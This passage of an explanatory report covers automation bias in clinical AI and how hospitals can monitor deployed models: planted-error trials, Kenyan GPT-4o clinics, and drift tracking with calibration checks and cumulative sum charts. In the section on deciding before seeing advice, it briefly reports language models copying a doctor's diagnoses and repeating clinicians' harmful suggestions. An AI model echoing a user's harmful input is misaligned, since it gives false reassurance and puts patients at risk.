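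The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than taking them from a real AI system, and gave each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. They told the doctors that the software had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it on current patients. The unsafe recommendations were doses that were far too high or far too low. One was a steep rise in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

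| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor would stop it or asked for senior help | Not given | 92% |
| Doctor asked for senior help after seeing it | 36% | 57% |

The study's abstract says 92% of doctors rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for help without stopping the advice. Doctors stopped roughly 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, asked for help with another 7, and did neither for the other 6. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected those 7. That is reasonable, but a doctor could ask for help without having spotted the error. Doctors had wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any AI advice.

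Senior doctors, with at least five years in intensive care, stopped slightly more unsafe recommendations than junior doctors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. Counting those requests, the two groups did about equally well.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the "nurse" made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds. Both were junior, and both switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, where the pressure might come from someone with authority over the doctor, as it did from the charge nurse in Adam Hart's case.

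The researchers also used eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of about 960 times when the advice was unsafe and about 700 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself.

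The same screen showed four explanations of the advice: how much better the software rated its dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the risk of death, which five measurements counted most, and which three past cases most influenced the advice. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to be reliable with so few doctors. The doctors rated the explanations useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

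The doctors looked back at the patient, the monitor or the chart no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They probably caught most of the errors by comparing the recommendation with the dose they had already chosen. This works when the doctor's information is right, but it would not have worked for the patient in the event log example, whose pressure read 13 too low because of a badly placed sensor. The doctor and the software would have started from the same wrong number, and only someone who went back to the bed would have found the fault.

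### When unsafe outputs are rare

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. A hospital probably wouldn't keep using a system that unsafe, so the results need adjusting for a safer one. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 recommendations if doctors still stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

| Unsafe outputs | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, missed | Safe, stopped | Share of overrides that catch an unsafe output |
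|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the simulation) | 276 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 284 | 6%, or one in 18 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | Fewer than 1 | 289 | Under 1% |

With 20 unsafe outputs, the doctors would override about 301 recommendations, including 17 of the unsafe ones. Many of the other 284 overrides would do no harm because they would replace one reasonable dose with another. But each override takes time, and if the software's advice is better than the doctors' on average, patients lose some of that benefit.

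If managers press doctors to override less often, doctors could accept more recommendations they are unsure about, and they would then probably stop fewer unsafe ones too. An override rate of 30% is therefore not evidence that doctors are stubborn, and a fall to 10% could mean that more unsafe recommendations are being followed.

The calculation assumes that doctors would still catch 83% of unsafe outputs when these are rare, but they may well catch fewer. A doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one closely, whereas every doctor in the simulation saw two unsafe ones among six patients. Doctors in the simulation also had no time limit and no other patients to care for at the same time, and those with eye-tracking data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

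Real errors may also be much smaller than the unsafe recommendations tested. Among the doctors with eye-tracking data, the final vasopressor dose differed from the unsafe recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe one by 0.04. The doses these doctors chose before seeing any advice differed from the group's average by about 0.04. An error of 0.30 is hard to miss, but in the event log example the recommender suggested raising the dose by 0.05, which would look like ordinary disagreement between colleagues.

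There are also reasons for optimism. On a real ward, a doctor may have known the patient for days and can examine more than a mannequin. A wrong noradrenaline dose shows in the blood pressure within minutes, and the doctor can reverse it. A small error usually does less harm than a large one. Still, 83% is probably closer to the best case than to what a hospital should expect on a busy night.

### Experiments with wrong advice

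Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system has not flagged it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Language models make catching wrong recommendations a current problem well beyond intensive care. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them and that doctors routinely ask them for second opinions. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested what happens when those opinions are wrong. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put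 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the loss was confined to those, it was about 28 points per flawed case. The doctors had twenty hours of AI training, more than most hospitals would give, and it did not prevent the lower scores.

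Wrong suggestions can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

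The intensive care doctors at Imperial did far better, perhaps because the unsafe advice they received was extreme and they had already committed to a dose. Mammogram ratings also have finely graded categories, so a wrong suggestion can look plausible. Given these differences, the results don't show which specialty is better at catching wrong advice.

The recent experiment closest to intensive care practice, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), used advice from a working model instead of planted errors. The researchers first tested the model, which recommends treatments, on the records of 6,928 patients. By a standard estimate, its choices were better than the doctors' overall, but not for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, with whom a doctor would most want help.

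In one study, 228 American critical care physicians each decided four to six complex written cases from a set of six, one of them without AI advice. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment for each case. Without advice, physicians chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. When they saw a single recommended treatment, they did so 56.3% of the time, though always following the recommendation would have resulted in a top-rated choice only 31.8% of the time.

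The improvement over no advice could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the software helped. It does show that the physicians could cope with poor advice, which many of them adapted. For example, a physician might accept the software's advice on fluid but choose a different level of vasopressor. When the advice was poor, treatments one step away from the recommendation were far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away.

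Physicians also showed signs of automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the software recommended 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they did not, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. An event log that recorded only "accepted" or "rejected" would omit most of this, because the physicians' most useful response to poor advice was to change it.

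### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

All of these experiments used written cases, images or a mannequin, and evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. Clinicians there could click a button to get advice from GPT-4o on the patient they were seeing. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 and judged that the advice in 115 (7.8%) included something potentially harmful.

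Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

Agweyu and colleagues counted clinicians as following 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap can be explained by the fact that following harmful advice often meant changing nothing. The reviewers had classed 37 of the 115 cases as major concerns. When the team rechecked these, many turned out to be matters of judgement, and most involved omissions, such as the software endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The error would then appear in the final notes unless the clinician changed them, whereas following beneficial advice usually requires a change.

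Some of the 67 errors were probably the clinicians' own, which the software failed to catch, so 67 of 115 (58%) probably overstates how often the software misled them. Those cases are still failures of the combined system, and they are realistic for intensive care, where a tired doctor may take matching output from the software as confirmation. But the 58% cannot be compared directly with the 17% of unsafe recommendations that the Imperial doctors did not stop.

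### Alerts that are usually false

With early-warning models, the more common danger is alert fatigue. Researchers have linked it to patient harm, and intensive care clinicians may be more vulnerable to it (Wong, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2023, *Facilitators and Barriers to Interacting With Clinical Decision Support in the ICU*).

Clinicians also fail to act on good advice when it comes as a warning. In a later trial of Penda Health's software, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts, which the software raised when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of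 the clinicians' decisions clinically unjustified. Some clinicians may have had reasons that the notes did not show, such as a patient who could not afford a test, but such reasons are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

One remedy is to interrupt clinicians less. Penda Health and OpenAI redesigned the Kenyan tool so that it appeared only when it detected a possible problem, and graded each problem by severity. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* that clinicians with this version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The researchers work for the two organisations that built the tool. Because the comparison group had no tool at all, the result does not show how much of the benefit came from fewer interruptions.

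Muting repeat alerts means fewer interruptions for doctors, but it can block correct alerts too. Raising the alert threshold or sending alerts to the bedside nurse first also spares doctors some interruptions, and either is usually safer.

When the model misses a case, no alert appears for staff to check. The only bedside protection is for staff to keep making their ordinary observations as if the model were not there, so hospitals should be wary of counting a reduction in those observations as a saving.

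### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians who write down a decision before seeing the software's answer can compare the two, which should make it easier to spot a shift towards the software's answer. All the Imperial doctors did this, so the 83% figure comes from doctors who already had this protection. Festor and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so nobody knows how much it helped.

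Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors who saw an AI's answer before giving their own diagnosis with doctors who saw it afterward. They gave 70 American doctors written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82% after seeing the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better.

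This is weaker evidence against deciding first than it looks, because the AI scored about 90% on its own, and doctors gain from relying on advice that is nearly always right. Deciding first is meant to protect patients when the advice is wrong, but the trial included no planted errors to test that. Even so, in the group that decided first, 12 cases (8%) scored worse on diagnosis and next steps after the doctor consulted the AI.

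Everett and colleagues also found that, in a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI appeared to be copying the doctor. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a more dangerous version, in which language models repeat a clinician's harmful suggestions. The doctor would then be reassured by the AI's agreement for no good reason. The doctor's first decision should therefore be recorded where the model cannot read it.

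Doctors in a busy unit wouldn't have time to record a decision for every output. A reasonable compromise is to require it only for high-risk treatments, and to have the software hide its suggested dose until the doctor has entered one. Entering a noradrenaline dose would take perhaps 20 seconds, since the doctor has to choose one anyway.

### Uncertainty ratings and explanations

If clinicians knew which outputs were doubtful, they could focus their limited attention on those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each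 recommendation. The colour reflected the average accuracy rating from three other language models.

The doctors with the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial with planted errors. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Half the recommendations were also wrong, which gave doctors good reason to notice red lights. In intensive care, three other models using the same faulty sensor could all show green.

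Software can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study of clinicians in which withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased the number of missed cases, possibly because people take a missing prediction to mean that nothing is wrong. A message such as "no reliable prediction for this patient" would be safer than a blank space.

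Explanations have a weaker record. The Imperial doctors paid them little extra attention when a recommendation was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, which is a problem for treatment recommenders because nobody can quickly look up the right dose.

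An explanation is more useful if the clinician can check it against the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations of this kind helped people return to the evidence when they read chest X-rays. For a noradrenaline recommendation, such an explanation would read "pressure 54 at 02:09, lactate from 21:30". A nurse can then check the sensor and see that the lactate result is nearly five hours old. A list of the five most important measurements would give her much less to check.

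Designers have also tried showing doctors several options instead of a single recommendation, in the hope that they would think for themselves. This did not help in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, about the same as with no advice. Those who saw options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. Some found the lists confusing. But one physician said the AI's advice made them think more because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

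### Asking someone else

Asking for a second opinion is the natural response when a doctor and the software disagree and neither is obviously wrong. Junior doctors in the Imperial study seemed to know this already, since they asked for help in most cases. Festor and colleagues conclude that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available.

Asking for a second opinion takes up the senior doctor's time. If a junior doctor received 20 recommendations in a night and called the senior about 70% of them, the senior would get 14 calls. Most would concern safe advice, and the senior might soon start answering without thinking. A unit could limit the calls to cases where the recommended dose differs from the junior's own by more than an agreed amount. The junior should describe the patient and ask for the senior's dose before mentioning the software's recommendation.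 Otherwise both doctors may anchor on the software's number.

Nurses can also give a second opinion, and a nurse has usually spent the most time with the patient. The Imperial script tested only whether a nurse could talk a doctor out of a decision. Researchers have not yet tested whether doctors listen when a nurse correctly objects to an AI recommendation.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

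During ordinary use, a hospital cannot tell how many unsafe recommendations its doctors catch, because nobody has a list of the unsafe ones. It can measure this by planting errors, since it then knows which recommendations are wrong. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Researchers have planted errors in experiments with doctors, including in Pakistan and at Imperial, but there seems to be no published study of planted errors in routine intensive care.

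A unit could test whether doctors notice a dangerous dose by adding invented patients to the recommender's normal screen during a quiet part of the shift, with software that blocks any order for them. Putting the dose into a real patient's record would be reckless, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when. Invented patients have no bed to visit, so testing whether doctors would find a slipped sensor requires a mannequin.

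The planted errors should vary in size. With noradrenaline, the unit might plant doses that are wrong by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. If doctors catch nearly all the largest errors but few of the smallest, the hospital knows it needs a fixed dose limit to catch the small ones. The unit should also include safe recommendations, since a doctor who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the unsafe ones.

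Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often doctors catch wrong recommendations. If they catch 17 of 20 planted errors, or 85%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If they catch 83 of 100, the range narrows to about 75% to 89%. To reach 100, a unit with 20 doctors would need to test each doctor on five planted errors. That is feasible over a year, but five errors are far too few to judge any one doctor. The results are better used to compare the unit's performance over time, for instance before and after an update to the recommender.

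## Watching performance across patients

Planted errors test whether doctors are paying attention, but not whether the model has got worse. A single clinician sees too few patients to notice a decline. If a nurse gets 12 alerts in a month and about 30% are usually correct, a month with two correct alerts could easily be bad luck. The system supervisor combines the alerts from every nurse and every shift, which makes it possible to tell bad luck from drift.

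### Kinds of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides drift into three kinds. The examples here are from intensive care.

- **Covariate shift:** the patients or measurements change, but the same measurements still imply the same risk. A unit might start admitting patients after heart surgery.
- **Label shift:** the event becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look much as they did before. Severe flu, for example, is rarer in summer.
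- **Concept drift:** the same measurements come to imply a different risk. If doctors start giving noradrenaline earlier, a patient on a low dose may be less ill than similar patients in the model's training data.

An update to an adaptive system can look like drift, so the supervisor needs to mark every new version on every chart.

A performance measure can fall even if the model has not got worse. In the first section's example, the positive predictive value fell from 30% to 14% only because the share of patients who deteriorated fell from 5% to 2%. A supervisor can check for this by dividing the positive predictive value by the share of patients who deteriorate. The result, called lift, was about 6 before the change and 7 after, so the model was still finding high-risk patients at least as well as before.

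### What to track and how often

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes the monitoring framework that Stanford Health Care uses. It covers whether the software is running properly, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each monitoring plan names the measures, when to review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. Without the last two, a hospital can collect measurements that nobody is responsible for acting on.

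The table shows a possible plan for the invented 20-bed unit's early-warning model.

| Measure | How often | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Daily, automatically | A broken data feed or a renamed laboratory test | Doctors order fewer tests for healthier patients |
| Alert rate | Daily, automatically | A fault, sicker patients or a new version | It can stay steady while the wrong patients get the alerts |
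| Positive predictive value | After each alert, on a chart | More false alerts | It falls when fewer patients deteriorate or when treatment works |
| Missed cases | Weekly | The model no longer recognises some patients | Someone has to look for patients who had no alert |
| Calibration | Weekly, using the past three months | Predicted risks are too high or too low | Errors in opposite directions can cancel out |
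| Overrides | Weekly | Worse outputs, or a change in staff behaviour | A low rate has more than one explanation |
| Results by patient group | Quarterly | The model serves one group worse | Small groups give unreliable figures |
| Time to treatment, deaths | Quarterly | The system helps more or less than before | Many other things affect them |

Missing inputs should be checked first because a computer can detect them before patients' outcomes are known. The population stability index is a common measure of how the share of patients in each category has changed. For each category, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new share and multiplies the difference by ln(new share ÷ old share), then adds the results across categories. If the share of patients with no recent lactate result rises from 10% to 30%, the index is 0.20 × ln(0.30/0.10) − 0.20 × ln(0.70/0.90), or about 0.27.

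*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a 2026 paper on governance for smaller companies, gives an index above 0.25 as an example trigger for an automatic warning. The lactate example would just exceed that threshold. But if the share of missing results had doubled from 10% to 20%, the index would be only 0.08. Losing a fifth of lactate results could matter a great deal to a sepsis model, so the unit should set its own limits for the inputs its model depends on most.

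The simplest check of calibration is to divide the number of patients who deteriorated by the number the model predicted. This ratio can hide serious errors. Suppose a model gives 800 patients a 2% risk and another 100 a 34% risk, so it predicts 16 cases in the first group and 34 in the second. If 26 and 24 patients deteriorate, the predicted and actual totals are both 50 and the ratio is 1, even though the model badly underestimated the risk in the first group and overestimated it in the second. The supervisor should therefore compare predicted and actual cases at several levels of risk.

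Comparisons between patient groups, such as the Bern team's chart of differences between the sexes, can reveal faults that an average hides. But they need a lot of data. If a group accounts for a tenth of a unit's alerts, detecting a change in that group takes about ten times as long as detecting the same change across the whole unit. Small units may have to pool their results with other units.

Some outcomes also arrive too late to be very useful. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) cites a proposal to use deaths within five days as an early indicator for a model that predicts deaths within 30. This gives a warning 25 days sooner, but it would miss a decline in the model's performance that affected only its predictions of later deaths.

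### What an override rate can show

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists override rates and response times among the measures hospitals should track. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also includes overrides in its plan for monitoring under European law. Overrides are easy to count if the event log records them, but hard to interpret.

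Suppose clinicians in two units each receive 1,000 treatment recommendations and override 50.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe, stopped | 18 | 20 |
| Unsafe, followed | 2 | 80 |
| Safe, overridden | 32 | 30 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Unit A, with a good model and attentive staff, can have the same override rate as Unit B, which has a poor model and staff who stop only a fifth of its unsafe recommendations. A manager who saw only that rate could not tell the units apart and might conclude that both were performing well.

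*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data from a system's ordinary use can support claims about its performance. An override count records what clinicians did, but the supervisor needs other evidence to judge whether they were right. For example, a specialist can review a random sample of cases in which clinicians accepted the recommendation, without knowing what the software advised. In unit B, 80 of the 950 accepted recommendations were unsafe, so a sample of 60 would contain about five unsafe ones. A sample of the same size from unit A would probably contain none. Even when a sample of 60 contains no unsafe recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, so the unit should repeat the review.

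Response times also help show whether doctors are checking the model's recommendations. If doctors typically accept a new vasopressor dose within two seconds, they cannot have checked the patient after seeing the recommendation, though they may already have been at the bedside. Planted errors are better evidence. If overrides fall but doctors still catch the same share of planted errors, the model has probably improved. If doctors also catch a smaller share, they have probably stopped looking closely.

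### The cumulative sum chart

Supervisors often compare a measure from one month to the next, but small numbers make this unreliable. Suppose a unit gets 40 alerts in four weeks and the underlying positive predictive value is 30%. By chance alone, 20% or fewer of the alerts will be correct in about one in nine such periods. A supervisor who investigates every such fall will usually find nothing wrong.

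A cumulative sum chart instead keeps a running score, so a small but persistent excess of false alerts adds up. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. To use it here, the supervisor chooses a normal value, such as 30%, and a worse value that the chart should detect, such as 20%. Each alert then changes the score according to how well it fits the worse value compared with the normal one:

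- A correct alert adds ln(0.2/0.3), or −0.41, because correct alerts are less likely if the positive predictive value has fallen to 20%.
- A false alert adds ln(0.8/0.7), or +0.13, because false alerts are slightly more likely in that case.
- If the score would fall below zero, the supervisor sets it to zero.

The table follows eight alerts.

| Alert | Result | Added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | +0.13 | 0.13 |
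| 2 | False | +0.13 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.41 | 0 |
| 4 | False | +0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | False | +0.13 | 0.27 |
| 6 | False | +0.13 | 0.40 |
| 7 | False | +0.13 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Correct | −0.41 | 0.13 |

Each false alert raises the score, and each correct one lowers it by about three times as much. While 30% of alerts are correct, the score tends to sink back to zero. If only 20% are correct, ten alerts typically include eight false ones and two correct ones, and the score rises by about 0.26. The supervisor investigates when the score passes an alarm limit, here set at 4. A run of 30 false alerts would be enough to reach that limit.

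Without the floor at zero, good performance in the past would hide a new problem. After 1,000 alerts with the positive predictive value at its normal level, the score would be around −28. If the positive predictive value then fell to 20%, the score would take more than 1,200 further alerts to reach 4.

Dividing 4 by the average rise of 0.026 per alert gives an estimate of about 155 alerts before the chart detects the fall. The true average is lower, about 125 alerts for a score that starts at zero, because the floor limits how far the score can drop. The table shows the average detection time at three alarm limits for a small unit with 10 alerts a week and a large one with 70.

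| Alarm limit | Alerts until detection | Small unit | Large unit | Alerts between false alarms | Small unit | Large unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 9 weeks | 9 days | 700 | 16 months | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 125 | 12 to 13 weeks | 12 to 13 days | 2,200 | 4 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 165 | 16 to 17 weeks | 16 to 17 days | 6,500 | 12 years | 21 months |

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The small unit should probably choose 3, since one unnecessary investigation every 16 months is acceptable if it means finding a problem several weeks sooner. The large unit can choose 5, because it would wait only a week longer than with 3 and would have far fewer false alarms. Running more charts also produces more false alarms. If the large unit ran ten independent charts with a limit of 4, one of them would give a false alarm about every three weeks.

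The chart works best for the change the supervisor designed it to detect. If the positive predictive value fell only to 25%, the score would tend to rise almost not at all, and detection could take several hundred alerts. The calculation also assumes that alerts are independent, so the unit should count only the first alert in each episode of illness. Otherwise a single patient with a faulty sensor could set off the chart's alarm.

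Someone also has to decide whether each alert was correct, using the silent trial's definition. This is harder than it may seem for an early-warning model.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A successful warning can look like a false one. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat 80 of the 100, without knowing which 40 those are, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the treated patients who would otherwise have deteriorated.

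| | Patients | Would deteriorate without treatment | Deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 32 | 16 |
| Untreated | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 24 |

In the silent trial, when nobody saw the alerts, the positive predictive value was 40%. After launch it appears to be 24%, although the model has not changed, because 16 patients avoided deterioration and their alerts count as false positives. A cumulative sum chart with 40% as its baseline would soon raise an alarm even though the system was working.

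The opposite error is also possible. If staff grew tired of the alerts and treated only 20 of the 100 patients, 36 would deteriorate. The positive predictive value would appear to rise from 24% to 36%, and the supervisor might report an improvement while more patients came to harm.

These treatment-altered outcomes distort any measure that compares predictions with what happened, including calibration and AUROC. The problem is worse for an adaptive system, which may retrain on the outcomes of patients whom treatment saved and learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Resetting the chart's normal value to 24% after launch helps only while doctors keep treating the same share of flagged patients with the same success.

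### Watching the untreated patients

In the table above, 8 of the 20 untreated patients deteriorated, which gives the correct rate of 40%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when a hospital can rely on untreated patients in this way. The researchers were from the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA.

Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, because doctors tend to treat those with high ones. An AUROC or overall error rate from the untreated group would therefore describe an unusual set of patients. Feng and colleagues instead monitor how often the event happens among patients with the same predicted risk. They show that this works if either of two conditions holds.

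One condition is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' decision to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment. This was true in the example because the doctors had no other information about which patients would deteriorate. If the doctors also used something in the records, such as the lactate result, the analyst could compare patients with the same predicted risk and a similar lactate.

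The other condition allows doctors to use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose experienced nurses can tell which flagged patients look worst, and doctors treat those first. Perhaps only 4 of the 20 untreated patients then deteriorate, which is 20% instead of the true 40%. If drift lowered the true figure to 30% and the gap stayed at 20 percentage points, the rate in the untreated group would be 10%, so the supervisor would still see the ten-point fall despite having the wrong level.

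Neither condition is easy to confirm. The gap could change if doctors began to distrust the model and relied more on their own judgement, which is most likely to happen when the model is getting worse. Feng and colleagues found in a simulation that the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30% when the doctors' behaviour changed at the same moment as the model's performance. They consider that timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had failed.

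The chart is a more elaborate form of the cumulative sum. A fixed alarm limit could produce too many false alarms because the mix of untreated patients changes as doctors' habits change. The software therefore sets the limit by simulating the outcomes that an unchanged model would produce for the patients seen so far. In tests, false alarms were still too frequent when the hospital had few patients from which to estimate normal performance.

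#### Why too much trust delays detection

The method depends on some flagged patients going without treatment. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who over-trusted the model, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. This over-trust substantially delayed detection when the model's performance changed mainly among high-risk patients, because almost none of them went untreated. It made little difference when the change affected low-risk patients just as much.

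The delay could be very long. Suppose the large unit needs 125 untreated alerts to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. If doctors treat 80% of its 70 flagged patients a week, 14 remain untreated and detection takes about nine weeks. If they treat 98%, one or two remain each week and detection takes more than a year and a half.

A hospital could get better data by randomly withholding the alerts for a small share of patients, an option Feng and colleagues mention for cases where it is ethical. That would be hard to justify for a warning shown to save lives, but easier to defend for borderline scores, where nobody knows whether an alert does more good than harm.

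"Untreated" is also hard to define in intensive care. A flagged patient might get antibiotics, a little fluid, or only more frequent checks by a nurse. Feng and colleagues assume a clear distinction between treated and untreated patients, and outcomes that are known immediately. An intensive care unit would have to choose its own definition of "untreated" and check whether its conclusions changed under other definitions.

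#### The nausea model

Feng and colleagues tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at UCSF. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from January 2018 to May 2019, and counted a patient as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They then locked the model, established its normal performance on 200 patients, and began monitoring the untreated patients from mid-December 2019.

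The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the change had begun in May. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and infection had affected many people's general health. Any of these might have contributed to the change, but the chart could not show which had.

In a second test, the model retrained itself after every ten patients. The researchers used 40% of the data for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring, because checking a model against patients it has learned from would give misleading results. The AUROC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63 with retraining. The chart detected no change in calibration.

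This is encouraging for adaptive systems, but monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, after the apparent change in May. The model's AUROC of 0.63 is also poor, so it was not very useful despite its good calibration. The whole exercise also used old records and assumed that the first condition held.

In simulations, retraining also delayed alarms. After a large change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later with retraining than without it, because the updates were partly correcting the problem. After a small change, more than half of the retrained models raised no alarm, often because they had already recovered. A supervisor of an adaptive system should therefore also chart how much the model has changed, since a lack of alarms could mean either that nothing happened or that the system corrected itself.

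### Later methods and their limits

Dolin and colleagues argue for formal statistical tests with a known rate of false alarms. A hospital would first test whether its patients or data had changed, then whether performance had fallen by more than a limit agreed in advance. If performance had fallen that far, the hospital would look for the groups of patients most affected. The limit is useful because, with enough data, even a trivial fall becomes statistically detectable.

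The main obstacle is that the performance tests need correct outcomes, which often arrive late or are expensive to obtain. Dolin and colleagues suggest using quicker substitutes or having experts review the most informative cases. These substitutes can also drift. For example, if a hospital uses antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, a new prescribing policy would change the measure without changing how many patients have sepsis.

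The paper describes gradual declines and changes within small groups as unsolved problems. It also leaves the analysis of causes to future work, so its framework does not replace Feng and colleagues' method for outcomes altered by treatment. The framework excludes language models.

Supervisors can also look for problems before any outcomes are known. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes a system that estimates how uncertain a radiology model is each time it checks for bleeding in the brain. A rise in uncertainty could alert the supervisor the same day. However, a model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, so a steady level is weak evidence that the model is performing well.

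### How much monitoring hospitals do

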